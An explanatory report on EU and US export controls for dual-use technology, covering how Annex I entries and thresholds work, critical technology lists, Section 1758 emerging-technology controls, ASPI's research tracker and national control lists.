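# Export controls on dual-use technology: what the control lists cover and what security planners consider strategic

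## Export control lists and strategic technology lists

Export controls are laws that forbid people to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government licence. States keep separate lists for weapons and other military goods. Dual-use rules cover goods, software and technology made for civilian use that can also serve military or weapons purposes. Much of this trade is harmless. Bromley and Brockmann (2021), in *Implementing the 2021 Recast of the EU Dual-Use Regulation*, give as examples the software in self-driving cars and chemicals used in toothpaste. A licence requirement therefore lets an official check the buyer, the destination and the likely use before the item leaves, rather than banning its export.

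Governments also publish critical technology lists. These policy documents name whole fields, such as artificial intelligence or quantum technology, as important for security, but do not themselves require licences. A laboratory's entire field may be on a critical technology list even if none of its equipment is on the control list.

### Dual-use items in law

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) governs dual-use exports in the EU. It defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, that can be used for both civil and military purposes, and it includes items that can be used to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. Other states define the term differently. According to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026), the definition in Chinese law also covers services and anything that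 might contribute to an increase in "military potential".

Taken literally, either definition would cover a lorry or a laptop, but meeting the definition does not by itself mean that an item needs an export licence. Article 3 of the EU regulation requires a licence (an "authorisation" in EU language) for the dual-use items in Annex I, the common EU control list. A control list is a legal list of items that need an export licence, each described by its technical characteristics.

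### What counts as an export

The EU definition of an export covers a crate crossing the border and a device in a traveller's baggage. It also covers sending software or technology by email, fax, telephone or other electronic means to a destination outside the EU's customs territory. Making a file available for download outside that territory also counts, as does describing controlled technology aloud over the phone. Lawyers call exports without a physical shipment intangible transfers. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal, expressly includes researchers among exporters, so an engineer who emails a controlled design from Paris to a co-author in Brazil has exported it. The same email to Helsinki stays inside the customs territory and is normally unrestricted.

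This definition is hard to apply to cloud storage because the server, the file's owner and the reader may be in three different countries. According to Bromley and Brockmann, the European Commission proposed in 2016 to clarify that uploading controlled material to a cloud does not require a licence. Member states could not agree, so the definition did not change. The preamble only recommends broad licences and common interpretations for such transmissions.

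The regulation has separate rules on technical assistance, which means instruction, advice, training or passing on skills, whether spoken or written. Since 2021 these rules have also covered assistance given inside the EU to temporary visitors who live elsewhere, such as guest researchers. The law firm Hughes Hubbard compares this with the US deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. The US rule requires a release of technology, whereas the EU rule could in theory cover a service that transfers no technical data. But the EU rule is much narrower in another respect, because it requires a licence only if the authorities have told the provider that the listed item concerned may be meant for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. A provider who already knows of such a use must notify the authorities,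 who then decide whether to require a licence.

Héau (2025), a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes universities' continuing difficulties with export controls and urges governments to strengthen the application of controls on intangible transfers in particular.

### Goods, software and technology

Annex I distinguishes between goods, software and technology. Software means one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium. Technology, in a narrower sense than in everyday speech, means specific information necessary for the development, production or use of goods, such as the drawings for a laser. It may take the form of technical data, including blueprints, formulae, algorithms and manuals, or of technical assistance.

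Technology is controlled only to the extent that it is "required" for a controlled item. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which contains the full text of Annex I as revised that year, limits the word to the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or extending the controlled performance. Suppose a company makes a battery cell whose performance puts it on the list. The recipe for the electrode that raises the cell's performance above the control threshold is required technology, but instructions for printing the label are not. The recipe stays controlled even if a customer wants it for an ordinary product.

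### How four regimes feed national law

Most entries begin in one of four international groups of supplier states, known as export control regimes:

- The Wassenaar Arrangement agrees by consensus on lists for conventional arms and related dual-use items.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime deals with missiles and other means of delivering weapons of mass destruction.
- The Nuclear Suppliers Group deals with nuclear material, equipment and related dual-use items.
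- The Australia Group deals with the ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons.

Export control regimes produce commitments between governments, and each government then has to write them into its own law. A regime's list therefore does not bind exporters directly. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states, not only regime members, to have domestic controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

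In the EU's 2025 update, the missile regime's changes took twenty months to bind EU exporters and the Wassenaar changes took a little over eleven. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists the sources of the changes as a missile regime document of 14 March 2024, a nuclear suppliers' document of July 2024 and a Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024. The Commission adopted the new Annex I on 8 September 2025. The Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, as the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains, and the text took effect on 15 November. The next revision took effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a customs software maker.

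Annex I applies directly in every EU member state, but national authorities issue the licences and pursue violations. The United Kingdom, which is outside the EU, amends its own lists by regulation. The latest changes went before Parliament on 3 November 2026 and were due to take effect on 1 December, according to a government notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). The UK government's consolidated list (2025) has a code letter beneath each entry that comes from an international agreement, W for Wassenaar or M for the missile regime.

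### One entry, taken apart

Annex I has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, from nuclear materials to aerospace and propulsion. One of the simpler entries, 3A001.e.1.b in the November 2025 version, covers "'Secondary cells' having an 'energy density' exceeding 350 Wh/kg at 20 °C".

| Part of the entry | Content | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Category | 3 | Electronics |
| Section | A | Equipment and components; software is in section D and technology in section E |
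| Item | 001.e.1.b | High energy devices, then cells, then "secondary" (rechargeable) cells |
| Threshold | More than 350 watt-hours per kilogram at 20 °C | Separates controlled cells from all others |
| Technical note | Voltage times capacity, divided by mass | Fixes the method of calculation |
| Exclusion note | Batteries, including single-cell batteries | Leaves batteries outside the entry |

The threshold is the numerical value at which an item becomes controlled. The single quotation marks in the entry have a function too: they tell the reader that a technical note nearby defines the term. For energy density the note gives

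energy density = nominal voltage × nominal capacity (in ampere-hours) ÷ mass (in kilograms).

The entry covers cells with an energy density exceeding 350 Wh/kg, so it does not cover a cell at exactly 350. A cell of 3.6 volts and 5 ampere-hours stores 18 watt-hours. If it weighs 70 grams, its energy density is about 257 Wh/kg, which is below the threshold. If a manufacturer reduced its weight to 50 grams, the energy density would be 360 Wh/kg and every export from the EU would need a licence.

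The exclusion note matters as much as the number, because the entry covers cells, the basic building blocks of batteries, but not batteries themselves, even those with a single cell. However, under a general note in Annex I, exporters should not defeat a control by putting a controlled component into an uncontrolled product if that component is the product's principal element and can feasibly be removed. Deciding what counts as a principal element means weighing quantity, value and know-how, so even this part of the law leaves some room for judgement.

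The European Commission's *List of 10 critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (2023) includes "Microelectronics, including processors" under advanced semiconductors, with no unit, threshold or exclusion. The phrase covers chips in washing machines as well as supercomputers, and the list's examples are explicitly not exhaustive. Annex I divides the same field into dozens of narrow entries. For example, one entry covers chips that convert analogue signals into digital ones, and those with a resolution of 16 bits or more are controlled only if they take more than 65 million samples per second.

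### Why one list is precise and the other broad

The regulation requires member states to set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties, and states commonly make unlicensed export a crime. Criminal law has to make clear in advance what it forbids. A limit on a battery cell's energy density does this, because a court can calculate the figure from the cell's weight, voltage and capacity. If the offence were exporting "microelectronics" without a licence, nearly every exporter of household appliances would be committing it, and prosecutors would decide which of them to charge.

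Everyday licensing also favours numerical criteria. Companies classify their own products, sometimes thousands of them, usually before any official has seen one. Some technical notes therefore refer the reader to the manufacturer's data sheet for the relevant figure. Numbers also help authorities in different countries classify the same product the same way. Agreement is harder under catch-all controls, which lack such numbers and require a licence for an unlisted item because of its intended use or user. Bromley and Brockmann cite reports by industry associations that member states differ significantly in how they interpret and apply these controls. Exporters have an interest in complaining, but the Commission took the problem seriously enough to propose remedies.

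Because the list uses precise thresholds, it controls a battery cell at 351 Wh/kg but not one at 349, although the two would serve a drone maker about equally well. A threshold also requires a measurable product, so it is poorly suited to thinking about technology that does not exist yet.

The European Commission's recommendation on its list of ten technology areas called the list a "living document" and described the selection criteria as forward-looking. According to DIGITIMES, the criteria include a technology's potential to transform whole sectors and to advance military capabilities, which cannot be expressed as a technical threshold such as watt-hours per kilogram. The Commission singled out advanced semiconductors, artificial intelligence, quantum technologies and biotechnologies, and asked member states to assess the risks of these four by the end of 2023. It is reasonable for planners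 to use categories that would be indefensibly vague in Annex I, because naming too wide a field leads to some unnecessary analysis, while the same mistake in a control list would put a licence requirement on every shipment.

### Other meanings of "dual-use"

The term "dual-use" adds to the confusion because in research funding it describes the purpose of a project. SIPRI uses "dual-use by design" for research that considers and enables both civilian and military applications from the outset, and notes that export controls do not automatically cover work funded under that label. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021–27, funds only research with an exclusive focus on civil applications. In July 2025 the Commission proposed allowing the programme's successor to support "dual-use actions". That would affect who can get a grant, but it would not change the control thresholds in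 Annex I. Having a civilian purpose or a military partner does not determine whether a project produces a listed item.

Biosecurity specialists use "dual-use" in yet another sense, typically for life sciences research that has a legitimate purpose, such as preparing for an epidemic, but yields knowledge that somebody could misuse to cause serious harm. The distinction is between benefit and harm, and the person misusing the results need not belong to an army. Biosecurity reviewers look at the experiment itself, even if nothing from it will ever leave the country, whereas export officials look at a particular item and its destination. From here on, "dual-use" has the export-law meaning unless otherwise stated.

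### Three questions for every case

Whether a list controls a given chip, program or research result comes down to three questions:

1. Is there an entry that describes this kind of good, software or technology?
2. Does the item meet the threshold in that entry?
3. Does an exemption apply, for example for research or publication?

An item that has no entry on the control list, or that falls below the threshold in its entry, needs a licence only if a catch-all control applies.

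Suppose a university laboratory in the EU builds a rechargeable cell with 400 Wh/kg and wants to send it to a partner in Brazil. Annex I has an entry for such cells, and this one exceeds the energy-density threshold. Researchers are most likely to misapply the exemptions. Annex I exempts technology that is "in the public domain" (available without restrictions on its further dissemination) or that amounts to basic scientific research. The public-domain exemption also covers software, but the basic-research exemption does not, and neither covers goods. The laboratory can therefore send its partner a published article explaining how to make the cell without a licence, but it needs a licence to send the cell itself.

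## Technology categories that governments call critical

The EU's list of critical technology areas includes "Smart grids and energy storage, batteries" under its energy heading, so it covers both the rechargeable cell in that example and ordinary cells below the control threshold.

### How the EU chose its priorities

The European Commission listed ten areas: advanced semiconductors; artificial intelligence; quantum technologies; biotechnologies; connectivity, navigation and digital technologies; sensing; space and propulsion; energy; robotics and autonomous systems; and materials, manufacturing and recycling.

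The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (Recommendation (EU) 2023/2113, 2023) uses three criteria to decide which areas to assess first. These are a technology's potential to transform whole sectors, "the risk of civil and military fusion", meaning that it could advance both domains or help someone undermine peace and security, and the risk of its misuse to violate human rights.

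The Commission placed the first four areas on the list above the rest. The recommendation gives a short paragraph of reasons for each but no scores or weights, so nobody outside the Commission can tell how close sensing or robotics came to joining them. In the paragraph on quantum technologies, the Commission concedes that their full impact "cannot yet be fully qualified".

The criteria also cover much more than weapons. *De-risking in action*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, welcomed the focus on "enabling and transformative" technologies, rather than just dual-use ones, as new thinking about economic security. That wider focus probably explains why the ten areas include solar panels and battery waste recycling.

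The three criteria do not cover whether a buyer could get the same technology elsewhere. This came up only in the risk assessments, in which member states and the Commission were to examine supply chains, chokepoints and the EU's position relative to its competitors. The Commission stressed that the choice of areas did not determine what measures would follow. An assessment might lead governments to subsidise a technology, develop it with partners or restrict access to it.

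### What followed in the EU

*Strengthening EU economic security* (2025), a policy paper issued jointly by the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief, reports that the EU had assessed all four priority technologies by December 2025. The recommendation had provided for classifying the final results, so outsiders can check little. In the paper, the Commission promised to update these assessments and add new ones. It also described how it would use such work for quantum technology. Officials would map European laboratories and companies, track foreign investments and partnerships, and pass the findings to the people responsible for investment screening, export control and research security.

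Most concrete follow-up has concerned investment. In January 2025 the Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments abroad in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, but not biotechnology. Sidley's *EU Addresses Technology Leakage Through Outbound Investment Monitoring* (2025) notes that this review applies to investments in any country, while the parallel US rules cover only certain Chinese companies. Member states had until 30 June 2026 to report the risks they found. A regulation adopted that month requires them to screen foreign investments in the same three fields, although National Law Review's *Harmonised, Not Uniform* calls its AI component "deliberately narrow".

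The recommendation did not add any entries to Annex I. The September 2026 update added some advanced computing chips to the list, but through the usual route of commitments made in the supplier regimes, as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported. The European Parliament's resolution *Role of trade in strengthening the EU's economic security* (June 2026) criticised the EU's reliance on "slow-moving multilateral regimes" and its limited capacity to respond to emerging technologies, and called for an urgent revision of the Dual-Use Regulation. The Commission had so far promised only to evaluate the regulation.

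### Lists in Washington

The White House's February 2024 list of critical and emerging technologies has 18 fields, each divided into subfields. Machine learning, for example, is a subfield of artificial intelligence. The list includes a warning that agencies should not read it as a ranking of priorities for policy or funding.

The Pentagon uses its list of critical technology areas to set priorities. In November 2025 it cut the list from 14 areas to six. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in a statement quoted by DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site, that "14 priorities, in truth, means no priorities at all." Lopez (2025) reports in *War Department narrows technology development focus to half dozen areas* that Michael wanted to get technology to troops faster.

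| | EU list, 2023 | White House list, 2024 | Pentagon list, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fields | 10 | 18 | 6 |
| Main use | Choosing subjects for risk assessment | Common reference for federal agencies | Directing military technology development |
| Artificial intelligence | Includes high-performance computing and cloud computing | Includes machine learning and foundation models | "Applied" AI, especially for command and control |
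| Energy | Fusion, hydrogen, solar power, batteries | Clean energy generation and storage | No separate field |
| Hypersonics (flight above five times the speed of sound) | Part of space and propulsion | Separate field | Separate field, for production at scale |

Even where the lists overlap, they can define the same field differently. The EU's examples of biotechnology are techniques such as genetic modification and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. The Pentagon lists biomanufacturing, whose aims, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), include producing critical minerals at scale. Work on gene drives is therefore on the EU's list but may not fall within any of the Pentagon's six areas.

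### Section 1758 and the fourteen categories

In August 2018 the US Congress tried to extend export controls to more technologies of strategic concern. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that were essential to national security and not covered by existing controls. The Commerce Department could then restrict their export.

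Once a technology was identified, the department had to require a licence, at a minimum, for exports to countries under a US embargo, including China, which is under an arms embargo. The technology would also count as a "critical technology" in foreign investment review. Jones Day's *The Emerging List of "Emerging and Foundational Technologies"* (2018) explains that a pilot programme already required investors to declare certain deals involving such technologies. A new entry on the control list could therefore complicate both a start-up's sales and its next funding round.

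The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US dual-use export rules, opened the process that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) named 14 "representative" categories:

1. Biotechnology
2. Artificial intelligence and machine learning
3. Positioning, navigation and timing
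4. Microprocessors
5. Advanced computing
6. Data analytics
7. Quantum information and sensing
8. Logistics
9. Additive manufacturing, such as 3D printing
10. Robotics
11. Brain-computer interfaces
12. Hypersonics
13. Advanced materials
14. Advanced surveillance

The AI category alone had eleven subheadings, ranging from neural networks to chips, and its examples included "game playing" and "teaching systems". The advanced materials category included functional textiles.

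Crowell & Moring's *Identifying and Defining Emerging Technologies Subject to Control for Export* (2018) found the list of emerging technologies largely consistent with a report on China that a Pentagon innovation unit had published earlier that year. That report dealt with Chinese investment in American technology companies, so its categories described where money was going and were not written to help customs officers decide which shipments to stop.

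At the time, most of what the categories covered was subject only to low-level US export controls, such as those on EAR99 items, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Commerce Department Requests Public Comments for Emerging Technologies' Export Controls*. EAR99 is the US label for items that fall under the export regulations but aren't listed on the control list. These items rarely need a licence unless they are going to an embargoed destination or are intended for a prohibited use.

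BIS asked for criteria to find "specific technologies within these general categories", and did not propose to control all 14 categories in full. It also said that it did not seek to extend its authority to fundamental research, the US term for research whose results are ordinarily published and are not restricted for proprietary or national security reasons. Some of the alarm that followed came from readers who mistook the notice for a draft control list.

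### Objections from universities and industry

Universities and companies still had reasons to worry. University associations urged BIS to preserve the exclusion for fundamental research and keep any new control narrow. The assurance in the notice did not fully address their concerns, because universities also handle equipment and unpublished company information that the exclusion does not cover. Under the deemed export rule, a new control-list entry could require a licence for a foreign doctoral student to work with either.

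The companies' main concern was foreign availability. If a German or Japanese competitor can sell the same product, a control imposed only by the United States moves the sale abroad, and the buyer still gets the product. The American company then has less money for research, which may weaken the technological lead the control was meant to protect. Many companies therefore asked BIS to act with allied governments and to restrict only technology that others could not easily supply.

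This argument had a basis in the statute, because Section 1758 requires officials to consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether they would limit its spread abroad. The argument is weaker where American companies are ahead, and even a brief delay can matter to a military planner. But a company that wanted to use it had to name a specific product, and the 14 categories rarely made that possible.

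### Why "machine learning" could not become an entry

Machine learning is a family of methods in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to examples. Anyone drafting an export control on it would first have to decide whether to control the chips that do the calculations (goods), the program that runs the training (software), or unpublished instructions for building that program (technology).

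A control-list entry for machine learning software needs a boundary, and the training method does not provide one. A program that learns to recognise objects in photographs can sort tomatoes or find tanks, and the training procedure may be the same for both except for the photographs used. An entry that said only "machine learning software" would cover both programs, along with spam filters and film recommendation systems.

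A numerical threshold based on accuracy depends on the test, since a program that recognises 95% of tanks in clear desert photographs may miss most of them in a forest. Size is easier to measure, but a threshold based on it dates quickly. BERT, a leading language model that Google released in late 2018, had up to 340 million parameters, the numerical values that a model adjusts during training. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. A threshold set just above BERT would soon have covered routine commercial products.

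Controlling technology instead of software brings in a test, shared by US and EU rules, of whether the technology is "required", meaning peculiarly responsible for a product's performance. General knowledge of how to train a neural network contributes to thousands of products and does not meet that test for any one of them. Much of it was also in published papers and freely available code, which US rules mostly leave uncontrolled, so a control would have fallen mainly on unpublished company work.

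Finally, the drafter would have to satisfy the factors in the statute. By 2018 researchers in Canada, Britain, China and many other countries were working on machine learning, so restricting exports of the whole field from the United States would have done little to limit its spread. It would also have burdened American companies, which would have needed a licence to show a Chinese engineer in their Seattle office the unpublished code of even a spam filter.

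BIS did manage to control one small part of the field. In January 2020 it listed software specially designed to train a deep neural network to analyse satellite images and similar geographical data automatically. The entry applied only to programs that did all of the following:

- give the user a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, such as a vehicle, in the images;
- standardise the scale, colour and rotation of those examples;
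- train the network to detect the object;
- find the object in new images by matching rotational patterns.

This entry does not cover general-purpose training programs or satellite-image programs that omit the rotation step. It sets no numerical threshold, but it lists functions that an exporter can check against a product, which would be impossible if it said only "machine learning". BIS used an existing procedure for temporary national controls and required a licence for every destination except Canada.

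### The narrow controls that followed

In October 2020 BIS announced controls on six more emerging technologies:

- machine tools that combine 3D printing with conventional cutting;
- software for designing the masks used in extreme ultraviolet chipmaking;
- technology for finishing the silicon wafers used in the most advanced chips;
- digital forensics tools that get around a device's security and extract its data;
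- software for analysing communications data handed over by telecoms companies;
- craft that fly to the edge of space without going into orbit.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had already agreed on all six in December 2019. BIS was therefore implementing a regime's decision, although Section 1758 was supposed to help the United States deal with technologies that the regimes had not yet reached. Following the regime gave companies the shared controls they had demanded, but it also made the pace depend on a consensus process, and the rule appeared more than two years after Congress passed the law.

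Others thought BIS was doing too little. In 2021 staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, criticised the Commerce Department for failing to carry out the task Congress had given it. Their complaint about speed was fair, but the number of entries is a poor measure of success, because one precise control on a tool that few suppliers make may matter more than ten on products available everywhere.

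BIS had also tried to decide which technologies were "emerging" and which were "foundational". Its 2018 notice covered only emerging technologies, and it requested comments on foundational ones separately in August 2020. Congress had not defined the two terms separately, and the legal consequences were the same for both. Many technologies fit either description. For example, a semiconductor material may have been familiar to physicists for decades but still be new to the factories that want to use it.

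In May 2022, in a proposed rule on four marine toxins, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would stop distinguishing between "emerging" and "foundational" technologies because trying to sort them had delayed controls. It would now call all of them "section 1758 technologies". The toxins illustrate the difficulty of sorting, since they occur naturally in marine organisms and are not themselves new.

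That August, BIS applied the new label to four more items from a Wassenaar agreement: two materials for high-power semiconductors (gallium oxide and diamond), software for designing a new type of transistor, and a combustion technology for more efficient engines. Dropping the distinction removed one delay, but officials still had to find an item within a broad field and describe it precisely.

### Counting highly cited papers

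Governments and journalists often cite the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department. The tracker ranks countries' research output in 74 technologies, using scientific papers and how often other researchers cite them. According to The Strategist, ASPI's commentary site, the dataset contains more than nine million papers published since 2005.

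ASPI takes the most-cited 10% of papers in each technology and divides the credit for each paper according to where its authors work (ASPI, 2024). If a paper has two authors in Delft and two in Hefei, the Netherlands and China each get half the credit. The country with the most credit over five years ranks first.

In the 2026 update, China leads in 69 of the 74 technologies for 2021–2025, up from 66 in the previous five-year period, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*. Jerry Coughter, writing for the innovation policy organisation SSTI, reports that in an earlier edition covering 64 technologies, the United States led in 60 in 2003–2007 and China led in 57 in 2019–2023.

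ASPI also rates the risk that one country will gain a monopoly in a technology. The risk is high if the leading country publishes more than three times as much highly cited research as its nearest competitor and has at least eight of the world's top ten institutions in that field. China now meets both conditions in 41 technologies, up from 33. The additions include machine learning and wide-bandgap semiconductors, which are used in high-power electronics. China produces 51.7% of the highly cited papers on these semiconductors, so the runner-up must produce less than about 17%.

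These figures are good evidence of where scientists are working and which results their colleagues use. They also give an early indication of the fields in which a country will have trained specialists, which matters to a planner looking ten years ahead. However, national totals favour large countries. Singapore is among the top five countries in only one technology, although its Nanyang Technological University is among the top ten institutions in 17.

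Military value is much harder to infer. ASPI says that its tracker measures research effort, not a country's current technological level. Iran ranks third in research on air-independent propulsion, which lets non-nuclear submarines stay submerged for weeks, but the ranking does not show whether Iran can build a working engine, fit it into a submarine and train a crew. ASPI's separate tracker of Chinese universities' links to the defence sector helps to show who might use the research, but not whether the research has led to a weapon.

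The counts also exclude unpublished work. Weapons laboratories keep their best results secret, and so do companies with valuable manufacturing processes. China recently overtook the United States in highly cited papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, but the companies that build the leading language models disclose little about how they train them. Researchers can also cite a paper for its use in medicine or advertising as readily as for any military application.

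The tracker is most directly useful to export control as evidence of how far other countries have developed a technology, which is one of the factors in section 1758. If Chinese researchers have produced a large body of work in a field, that suggests an American control on general know-how in the field would achieve little, but it is weaker evidence about a particular machine that only one company can make.

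## How the EU control list is made and extended

A technology can top the citation rankings and appear on every critical technology list without any product that uses it needing an EU export licence. A licence requirement usually comes from an entry in Annex I, which the European Commission can add only after governments have committed to controlling the item. Without that commitment, an individual EU state may still list the item in its own law, or its officials may intervene in a particular export because of what the buyer might do with it.

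### What a listing does

Article 3 of the Dual-Use Regulation requires a licence to export the items listed in Annex I, which number more than 1,800 according to the European Commission's annual *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The list is divided into ten categories by branch of engineering: nuclear materials and equipment (category 0), special materials (1), materials processing (2), electronics (3), computers (4), telecommunications and information security (5), sensors and lasers (6), navigation and avionics (7), marine (8), and aerospace and propulsion (9). None is specific to AI, quantum technology or biotechnology, so a quantum physics group has to look for its amplifiers under electronics and its processor under computers.

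Many exporters of listed items do not apply for a licence for each sale. A general authorisation, EU001, covers most listed items going to ten destinations, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, if the exporter notifies the authorities and meets the conditions. Of the 133,470 authorisations and notifications that the Commission counted for 2024, 89,388 fell under EU-wide general authorisations. The total value was €77.6 billion, or 3% of the EU's exports of goods. Authorities refused 487 applications, worth €0.2 billion. The low refusal rate may understate the effect of the controls, since a company that expects a refusal may not apply. Exporters can still get licences to sell listed items to China, which accounted for 36% of the value of individual licences, more than any other country.

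### How the Commission amends Annex I

Annex I is part of a regulation that the European Parliament and the Council passed jointly. Amending such a law normally requires both institutions to agree and takes a long time, so Article 17 lets the Commission update the annex through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission consults experts from every member state and then adopts a text, which Parliament and the Council can reject but not rewrite.

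The European Commission has limited power to amend the list. In the preamble to an earlier update, it said it could do so in conformity with commitments that states "have accepted as members of the international non-proliferation regimes", or that follow from treaties they have ratified. It cannot add a technology simply because its own risk assessment found the technology dangerous, so the ten critical technology areas of 2023 did not lead directly to new entries. Most of the commitments have to come from national governments, because the EU itself belongs to only one regime, the Australia Group, and is an observer in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

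The European Commission used this power seven times between September 2021 and December 2025, according to its July 2026 report. Six of the acts updated the list of items. The other, in May 2022, removed Russia from the destinations that general authorisations cover. Parliament and the Council had granted the power for five years from 9 September 2021, and the Commission argued for another five.

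### Why consensus became hard to reach

Any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia, can block a new entry. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, the United States and their partners cut off many of Russia's technology imports, but they still needed Russia's consent to add a Wassenaar control.

The Arrangement's members still agreed on a revised list in December 2024 and took further decisions in 2025, and the Commission copied both sets of changes into Annex I. But according to the University of Liège, the regimes could not reach unanimity on some of the risks behind the EU's 2025 update, although every EU state supported controls. A government that wanted to control an item on which the regimes disagreed could wait for them to agree or use its own law.

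### National lists

Article 9 of the regulation lets a member state ban the export of an unlisted dual-use item, or require a licence for it, on grounds of public security or human rights. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021) notes that the previous regulation already gave states such a power and that the 2021 regulation expanded it. The current text expressly includes the prevention of terrorism among these grounds.

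The Netherlands used Article 9 to control exports of advanced chipmaking equipment. Its order took effect in September 2023 and covered, among other things, lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for these machines. The order first covered the more precise of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, and the government extended it to two older models in 2024. The order was a response both to the stalemate in the Wassenaar Arrangement and to US pressure to restrict sales to China.

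According to *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026), by 2026 the Dutch list also covered machines that deposit thin films on a wafer, etch material away or measure the result, and related software and technology. The compilation contains the lists of Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. Spain's list includes quantum computers, surveillance systems and equipment for 3D printing with explosives and similar energetic materials. Finland's covers high-performance chips and related computers. Unless an entry provides otherwise, these lists apply to every destination outside the EU's customs territory, and the general notes and definitions of Annex I apply to them too.

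Suppose a Dutch company wants to sell an etching machine to a chip factory in Taiwan. It first checks Annex I. If the machine matches an entry there, the company needs an EU authorisation and the national list makes no difference. If not, the company checks the Dutch order, which has its own technical criteria. A machine that meets them needs a licence from the Dutch authorities whether it is going to Taiwan or to China, although officials may well decide the two applications differently.

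If the company instead sells the machine to a factory in Dresden, the sale is a transfer within the EU and normally needs no licence. Suppose the German owner wants to sell it to a buyer in Shanghai five years later. The exporter is now in Germany, so the Dutch order no longer applies directly.

Article 10 partly closes this gap by letting one member state rely on another's published list, which is why the Commission compiles the lists. But the Dutch entry binds the German seller only once the German authorities have told the seller that the machine may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. If they have not heard about the sale, or see no such threat, Article 10 does not require a licence.

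Germany's own list might still cover the machine. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026), which collects the national measures, reproduces the German entries in full. One covers equipment for isotropic dry etching (removing material in all directions with a gas or plasma) if it etches silicon-germanium at least 100 times as readily as silicon. Chipmakers need this selectivity for their newest transistor designs. The German entry exempts the EU001 destinations, so it would not apply to a sale to Japan. Two neighbouring EU countries can therefore treat the same machine differently, which is awkward in a single market where a company can move it between them without a licence.

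Other national entries deal with much humbler goods:

- Germany requires a licence for air-cooled aircraft engines of 100 to 600 cubic centimetres that can power drones, if they are going to Iran.
- Italy controls piston engines for aircraft and drones bound for Armenia, Iran, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan.
- Spain lists ammonium nitrate above a set nitrogen content, but not in high-density fertiliser.
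- Lithuania bans a long list of goods, including smartphones, ball bearings and lorries, from leaving by road across its borders with non-EU countries.

Lithuania's list uses customs codes instead of performance thresholds. A border guard can apply it without knowing how precise a bearing is, but it covers bearings for both washing machines and missiles. Omitting thresholds is easier to defend when the ban applies only to certain road crossings, whereas an EU-wide licence requirement for every smartphone would be unworkable.

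Nineteen of the 27 member states reported measures under Article 9. Fewer have a working list, because several, including Austria and Slovenia, reported only a general power to control unlisted items. The count may also miss recent measures. The note has a "no" for Belgium, but the Flemish government had adopted an Article 9 control on certain exports to Israel three months earlier, as Chaudfontaine Newsletter's *Issue #62* (2026) reported.

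### The 500 series

The Commission had been seeking to turn such national controls into EU-wide ones. In a White Paper of January 2024, it proposed adding to Annex I items that the regimes had not controlled because their decisions were delayed. It also proposed a senior forum for political coordination, a mechanism for coordinating new national lists and an early evaluation of the regulation. The public consultation drew only 23 replies.

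The obstacle was Article 17, which ties the annex to commitments that states have accepted as members of the regimes. On 23 May 2025, the member states resolved this by informing the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission put that phrase in the preamble to Delegated Regulation 2025/2003, where it links the new entries to the wording of Article 17. The word "also" is probably there because Cyprus does not belong to the Arrangement.

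The legal question is whether a commitment by members of a regime must also be a decision of the regime itself. Article 17 refers to commitments that states have accepted as members, and it does not expressly require every other member to have accepted them too. On that reading, the EU states can make a commitment among themselves and the Commission can act on it. A sceptic could argue that a commitment accepted as a member of a consensus body normally means one that the body has agreed. The introduction to Annex I also says the list implements "internationally agreed dual-use controls", which only loosely describes an agreement among EU governments. The Commission's reading is defensible, and neither Parliament nor the Council stopped the regulation, but it broadens a provision that its drafters wrote with the regimes in mind.

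The new entries have numbers in the 500s. In Annex I, the first of the three digits after the letter shows where a control came from: 0 for Wassenaar, 1 for the missile regime, 2 for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 3 for the Australia Group and 4 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 3B501, for example, 3B means electronics equipment and the 5 means that the regimes had not adopted the control. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, this was the first EU update to include items that the multilateral regimes had not agreed on.

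When the regulation took effect on 15 November 2025, Annex I gained controls on quantum computers and their cryogenic electronics, several kinds of chipmaking equipment, and advanced computing chips. It also gained controls on 3D printers that work with metal and on machines that synthesise peptides, the short chains of amino acids used in many medicines. Some additions fell outside the 500 series because the update also included changes the regimes had agreed in 2024.

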